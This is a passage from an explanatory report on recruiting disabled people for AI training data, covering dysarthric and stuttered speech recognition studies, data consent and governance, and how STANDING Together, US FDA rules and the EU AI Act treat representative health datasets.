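Dysarthria varies so much from person to person that training a speech recogniser on other people's recordings can only partly help a given speaker. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (Raja, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of other people's recordings from that of the speaker's own, using a small version of Whisper and TORGO's eight dysarthric speakers.

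| What the model learned from | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| Typical speech only | 70.9% |
| Then six other dysarthric speakers | 49.3% |
| Typical speech, then the speaker's own recordings | 36.5% |
| Typical speech, then other dysarthric speakers, then the speaker's own recordings | 36.5% (best versions 32.6%) |

The paper's main result, a fall from 71% to 32%, uses the best versions of the last method. On average, that method did the same as training on the person's own recordings alone, so 32% is probably optimistic. The fall from 71% to 49% is the better estimate of what recruiting other people achieves for someone who has never recorded anything. However, the error rate stayed the same for one speaker with mild impairment and rose slightly for another.

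Recordings from other people with dysarthria also reduce how much each new user has to record. A model trained first on other dysarthric speakers had an error rate of 36.4% with 128 of the user's phrases, about the same as the 37.0% for a model without that training that used 256.

In *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database*, Xiao, Peng and Zhang (2025) found a clearer benefit in Mandarin. They had about ten hours of speech from each of seven people with dysarthria. For all seven, a model trained on everyone's recordings made fewer errors than one trained only on that person's. One speaker's character error rate fell from 41.2% to 28.1%. But more speakers did not always help, since leaving one person out of the training data lowered another's error rate from 28.8% to 25.2%.

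Fine-tuning can also make a recogniser worse at typical speech. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same Mandarin collection in which fine-tuning raised the error rate on typical speech by between 1.5% and 3.2%. If those are percentage points, the increase is serious, because leading recognisers get fewer than 3% of characters wrong on that benchmark.

The loss is avoidable, at least for some products. Microsoft ran its usual tests on typical speech as it added the project's recordings, and adjusted the training until accuracy on typical speech held steady or rose slightly. A company could instead offer a separate model for impaired speech, but then users would have to tell the software about their impairment or let it try to detect the impairment.

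### Recording impaired speech in Ghana

Most recordings of impaired speech are in English. In the 61 collections covered by Muller and colleagues, 64% of the 2,057 speakers with dysarthria speak English, and nearly all of these English speakers come from the Speech Accessibility Project. People who speak other languages therefore benefit much less from the project.

Wiafe, Ekpezu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition*, recorded 50 hours of Akan, a major language of Ghana, from people with cerebral palsy, cleft palate, a stammer or speech impaired by stroke. The researchers adapted a phone app they had built for typical speech. The original version rejected recordings with more than three seconds of silence, which would have excluded many people who stammer or speak slowly. The researchers removed that rule and raised the maximum recording length from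 30 seconds to 60. Participants described pictures, so they did not need to read, and the team added simpler pictures for people with cognitive impairments.

Speech therapists recruited participants, held the phone for those who could not, and sometimes told a short story to help participants begin. Two language experts independently transcribed each recording, and another pair settled any disagreements. Where possible, transcribers worked through one speaker's recordings in succession, because listeners understand an impaired voice better as they get used to it.

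The sample is still uneven. People with cerebral palsy made more than half of the 14,312 recordings. The 295 recordings from people who had had a stroke all came from men, and women made 149 of the 1,826 cleft palate recordings. Nobody with the most extreme impairment took part. The researchers recruited whoever they could reach, and found that people with severe motor impairments could not record without supervision. A target for each condition and sex would have shown these gaps early, although filling them would have taken more time and money.

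### Labels from people who stutter

Recruiting people does not help much if someone else mislabels their data. SEP-28k, a widely used collection of stuttered speech, has about 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts. Its labellers had learned about stuttering from written descriptions and examples. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, report low agreement among them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce, they scored 0.11 for stretched sounds and 0.25 for blocks, when a speaker gets stuck on a sound. Researchers who stutter later checked 2,621 of these clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them. The original labellers had often marked ordinary pauses and filler words as stuttering.

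Tang, Li and Wu developed guidelines with AI professionals who stutter and with speech therapists, then asked participants to review the labels on recordings of their own speech. People who stutter noticed signs that fluent listeners tend to miss, such as a change in breathing. The guidelines therefore warn developers against trimming silences from recordings, a common step in training speech recognisers.

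Even people who stutter and experienced therapists sometimes heard the same clip differently, so changing the labels does not prove that the new ones are correct. A stronger test would train one recogniser on each set of labels and compare how well they transcribe speech from new speakers who stutter.

In 2026, the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) also opened enrolment to adults who stutter, with mentors from the non-profit AImpower.org, and to deaf and hard-of-hearing adults, with mentors from Gallaudet University. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Project partnering with AImpower.org to recruit people who stutter* (2025) quotes the disability movement's motto, "Nothing About Us Without Us," as the non-profit's reason for joining.

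### Control of the data after collection

Participants usually decide once, on a consent form, what may happen to their data. The Speech Accessibility Project's form allows both research and commercial use, and researchers must promise not to identify anyone. Participants can withdraw later, and researchers must then leave their recordings out of future experiments. But the data agreement that Muller and colleagues signed treats a trained model as a research result, which its makers can keep using and selling even if it was trained on recordings from someone who has since withdrawn.

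Some researchers want communities to share these decisions. In a data trust, a trustee manages people's data and must act in their interests. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together who may use them. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, tried a simpler method with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each organisation was curating 400 photographs of its members for AI training. The researchers helped the organisations add rules on permitted uses, safeguards and respectful portrayal to standard copyright licences.

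The organisations still worried that they could not monitor how others used the photographs or enforce the licences. They had good reason for caution, because people have used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. Health data would be harder to govern with licences, since a licence cannot undo the disclosure of a diagnosis.

### Arguments for and against recruitment

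*Training Data Tell Us a Lot* (2025), a policy study from the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that nobody can expect a health tool to work well for people who are grossly under-represented in its training data. The speech results support this for a group nearly absent from the data, but they do not show that every group needs a larger share. For several groups in medical images, a larger share made little difference.

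Developers still need to recruit members of a group in those cases, because they have to test a model on them to find out whether it works for that group. Critics who cite the experiments that found no effect are arguing about training data, and researchers could run those experiments only because they had enough men and women to test on.

Cost is the most practical objection. At $180 each, paying 2,000 speakers costs $360,000, and paying a caregiver for each could add $180,000. Mentors, transcribers and software cost extra. For the eye disease test, the same payment would come to about $5 million for 27,800 people recruited at random and $1.8 million for the oversampled 10,000. Organisations can spread the expense by sharing data. Five competing companies paid for one collection of speech instead of each recording its own, and about 65 organisations now use it.

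Small groups most need recruitment, but their members are also the easiest to identify, which makes their privacy harder to protect. Muller and colleagues cite an experiment on matching anonymous recordings to known voices. When the software made 100,000 comparisons, it produced two false matches for every 100 true ones. With six million comparisons, false matches outnumbered true ones. Someone who already knows that a person belongs to a small study has few voices to compare, so a match is more likely to be right. If a study has only one participant, the country, condition and clinic may be enough to identify that person without a voice recording.

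Protecting participants' privacy can also undermine the purpose of recruiting them. The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois, collects race, ethnicity, age and gender but releases only totals, so outside researchers cannot check whether a speech recogniser works equally well for Black and White people with dysarthria. The project could run such comparisons itself and publish the results by group. State privacy laws also keep residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington out of the project. *Market shaping via digital public infrastructure for assistive technology* cites an analysis that found gaps in how datasets about disabled people document race, ethnicity and gender.

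Recording speech for a dataset takes effort, and the people recruited may tire easily when they speak. Breaks, helpers and payment reduce the burden, as does collecting data that many teams can share. Some software also needs recordings from each user before it works, and Raja and colleagues' results suggest that a shared dataset could halve the amount each user has to record.

*Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raises the most fundamental objection, arguing that developers usually ask disabled people for training data or for feedback on a finished system but give them little say over its goals, labels or uses. Some of the resulting software aims to make people seem less disabled, for example by correcting stuttered speech or training autistic people to behave like non-autistic people. More recordings would make such software work better but no more welcome. In the KFF podcast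 episode *AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Uché Blackstock makes a similar argument about health care and calls for the communities that AI tools are meant to serve to help govern them.

The projects described here only partly answer this objection. Advocacy groups helped the Speech Accessibility Project design its prompts and recording process, and they review how it obtains consent. But the companies that fund the project get the data first, and each decides which products to build with it. People who stutter had more influence over the guidelines for labelling stuttered speech, because the senior researcher on that study stutters.

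## Standards and law on representative health data

The Speech Accessibility Project recruited disabled speakers because its organisers and funders chose to. Several standards and laws are now meant to make such efforts routine. Some cover disclosure of who is in a dataset, while others cover results for each group or recruitment. Most are voluntary, and the two with legal force have not yet taken effect for medical AI.

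### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations for health datasets used in AI. Eighteen are for people who build datasets, and 11 are for people who use them to develop or test products. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) explain how they wrote the recommendations. Their funding was originally for bias relating to race and ethnicity, but they widened the scope because the characteristics that affect people's health differ between countries. Caste, for example, matters only in some places.

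The team drafted 30 items from a review of existing guidelines and a survey of experts, then put them to several rounds of voting, revising the wording between rounds. The first online round had 194 voters and the second had 106. A third round, with 71 voters, covered one item added late. No item reached the 75% vote needed to exclude it. In June 2023, 26 people met for two days in Birmingham, England, to reword the items and choose which to keep. They kept those that at least 70% supported, which removed three of the 32 candidates.

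Alderman and colleagues report contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. The voters came from 25 countries, and the 58 include countries where people had only read the drafts on the project's website. The team acknowledges that working online and in English excluded some people, and that tired voters may have accepted most items without much thought.

Several of the 18 items for dataset builders concern people missing from the data. Builders should name any group they know to be absent and give the reason. Alderman and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial that under-represents people with mobility impairments because they could not easily attend the eligibility appointment. Builders should also report the proportion of entries marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and whether some groups have more missing data than others. They should describe how the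 collection method may have excluded people, for example through a questionnaire in only one language.

Other items cover errors that recruitment cannot fix. Builders should describe how they produced the labels and identify any that stand in for something else, such as the cost of care used as a measure of need. They should also identify measurements that may be less accurate for some groups, such as pulse oximeter readings.

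Under the 11 items for users, a developer should decide before any testing which groups might be at risk of worse results, include them in the data where possible, and state which are missing. It should publish the product's accuracy for each group, with a margin of error, and compare it with the overall figure. If there is no data on a group, the developer should explain why. It should also look for gaps in accuracy for groups it had not identified in advance, and report whether it used different thresholds for different groups. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such adjustments, because researchers still disagree about whether they are valid.

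The 29 items deliberately do not name race, sex or disability. The explanatory notes list disability among the characteristics that may be relevant and cite people with severe disabilities as an example of a group at risk everywhere. A builder who reads only the items could follow them carefully without considering disability.

The items for builders and users can also conflict. When details could identify people, builders may publish totals instead of individual records, as the Speech Accessibility Project does for race. Developers cannot calculate accuracy for each group from totals.

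A hospital archive with no Black patients can meet the recommendations if its documentation includes this fact and the reason for it. Alderman and colleagues want people to see such disclosure as a strength of a dataset. That is sensible for existing archives, since nobody can go back and recruit different patients. But the documentation does not make a model trained on the archive any more accurate for Black patients. It helps them only if a later developer reads it and chooses other data, or a hospital reads it and tests the product before using it.

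### Evidence of uptake

Laws and Cockburn (2025) report in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that the UK and Australian medical device regulators have acknowledged the recommendations, as has the UK's Medical Research Council, a research funder. They add that adoption still needs work. Laws helped write the recommendations.

There is little sign that dataset builders produce this kind of documentation. In *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026) broke the 18 items for builders into 51 pieces of information and checked how many of them five existing documentation templates request. The most complete template, Healthsheet, requests 29. Thirteen of the 51 are in none of the templates, including how the builders tried to reduce bias and how labelling may have introduced it.

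Heinke and colleagues then searched for completed templates and found 260, of which 18 described health datasets. They finished searching in September 2024, three months before the STANDING Together paper came out, so the counts do not reflect its effect. The search would also have missed templates that companies keep private. The counts show how few completed templates were public when the recommendations appeared.

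The likely reason is that the people who build datasets do the work of documenting them, while others benefit. Heinke and colleagues needed more than two months and over 15 people to complete a Healthsheet for one diabetes dataset, and they know of no career or funding reward for doing it. In their small survey, people who use health datasets rated the templates useful or very useful in 37 of 45 evaluations. Funders or journals would change the incentive by refusing undocumented datasets, but Alderman and colleagues leave that decision to each organisation.

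### Diversity plans for American trials

US law focuses instead on recruitment. In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which requires the company or institution running certain studies to give the FDA a diversity action plan with enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. According to RAPS's *FDA issues diversity action plan draft guidance*, the requirement covers certain late-stage trials and other pivotal studies of drugs, biologics (such as vaccines and antibodies) and medical devices. Pivotal studies supply the main evidence that a product works. The FDA can waive the requirement.

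Congress also told the FDA to issue guidance on the plans, but the agency missed the first deadline. It released a draft on 26 June 2024 and took comments until 26 September, according to Foley's *Clinical Trials* (2024). The draft explains which studies need a plan, what the plan should contain and how the FDA will judge requests for waivers. It replaced a draft from April 2022 that covered only race and ethnicity.

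The FDA took its draft *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) off its website in January 2025, after the change of administration, and later put it back. In a notice now on the page, the health department says that a court ordered it to restore the site to its version of 29 January 2025, and that the page "does not reflect reality".

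The 2022 law gave the FDA nine months from the end of the comment period to publish a final version, so it was due in late June 2025. In September 2026 the page was still labeled "Not for implementation".

Congress applied the duty only to studies that begin enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes its final guidance, so the delay means nobody has to submit a plan now. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) calls the diversity drafts obsolete, which fairly describes the agency's attitude. But the FDA cannot repeal a statute, and publishing a final version would start the 180 days.

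Even if the law were in force, it would probably affect few AI products. For devices, it amends section 520(g) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which governs clinical studies of devices still under investigation. Nearly all AI devices reach the market by the 510(k) route, often without a new clinical study, so there is often no enrolment to plan. A plan would also cover only the people in the study that tests the product, not those in the data used to train the model.

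In December 2025 the FDA finalised *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), which revises a 2020 guidance document. It advises companies to consider disabilities, coexisting illnesses and extremes of weight, as well as sex, race, ethnicity, age and place of residence. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the guidance no longer uses the word "diversity", which was prominent in the 2020 version, and does not require diversity action plans. The guidance recommends that companies drop exclusions that lack a strong scientific or clinical reason, and make trials easier to join through fewer visits, electronic consent and staff who travel to participants' homes.

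The FDA guidance is a set of recommendations, and it covers drugs and biologics but not devices. It could still affect AI indirectly, because developers train models on trial data, which lacks anyone the trial excluded. King & Spalding also criticises the guidance for not explaining how the FDA will tell a real difference between groups from chance. It is also hard to tell the two apart when testing AI models on small groups.

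### The FDA's draft on AI devices

The FDA's main document on AI products is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft it released on 6 January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). It recommends that manufacturers applying to sell a device that uses AI describe, among other things, how well their data represent the intended patients and how the device performs for separate groups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency increasingly expects these steps.

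FDA guidance does not bind companies, but they have good reason to follow a draft when the FDA will review their application. The FDA put the final version of the guidance on its lower-priority B-list for fiscal year 2026. If companies followed the recommendation and the FDA published the results, hospitals would have the comparisons that are missing from most of the FDA's summaries.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

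Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will set data requirements for manufacturers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most medical devices that use AI. The data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom hospitals will use the system. Manufacturers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination. A separate article requires a product's instructions to give its performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

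These duties will apply to medical devices later than planned. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the European Parliament, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Medical devices are in the second category.

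MedTech Europe (2026), the industry trade association that had asked for a postponement, describes it as a two-year delay from August 2026. But the original Act set August 2027 as the date for AI in regulated products, so the delay for devices is one year.

The EU may change more than the start date. Manufacturers will have to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's existing device regulations, and the industry objects to the overlap. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device regulations the main framework. If the proposal passes, Article 10 may apply to medical devices in a different form, or not directly.

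European privacy law treats data on race and disability as sensitive, which makes them harder to use. The Omnibus also adds Article 4a, which gives a legal basis for using such data to address bias, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The use must be strictly necessary, and anonymised or synthetic data must not be enough for the purpose.

### One product under five sets of rules

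| | Main demand | Groups named | Disability | Force for AI devices in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Disclosure, and results by group | None in the items | In the explanatory notes | Voluntary |
| US law of 2022 and draft of 2024 | Recruitment goals | Age, sex, race, ethnicity | Not among the goals | None until 180 days after final guidance |
| FDA trial guidance, 2025 | Easier recruitment and fewer exclusions | Sex, race, ethnicity, age, residence | Named | None (drugs and biologics only) |
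| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | Results by group | Sex, age, race, ethnicity as examples | Left to the manufacturer | Advisory |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Representative data and checks for bias | The people the system will serve | Not named | Starts 2 August 2028 |

Suppose a company trained chest X-ray software on an archive in which 5% of patients are Black and no record shows who uses a wheelchair. Under STANDING Together, the archive's documentation would include both facts, and the company would publish the software's accuracy for Black patients and explain why it has no figure for wheelchair users. The American law would matter only if the company ran a pivotal study on new patients, in which case it would set a goal for Black participants but could leave out wheelchair users. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the company would have to show that the archive's patients resemble those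 of the hospitals that will buy the software, so 5% might be enough in one country and too low in another.

A representative dataset can still include too few people from one group to show whether software works less well for them. If a company tests its software on 1,000 ill people and 5% are Black, it has 50 ill Black patients, but it needs 139 to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum number.

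STANDING Together asks builders to include data on relevant characteristics "when available", but none of the five requires hospitals to ask patients about disability. Until hospitals do, the company can follow every rule in the table and still be unable to find out how often its software misses disease in wheelchair users.
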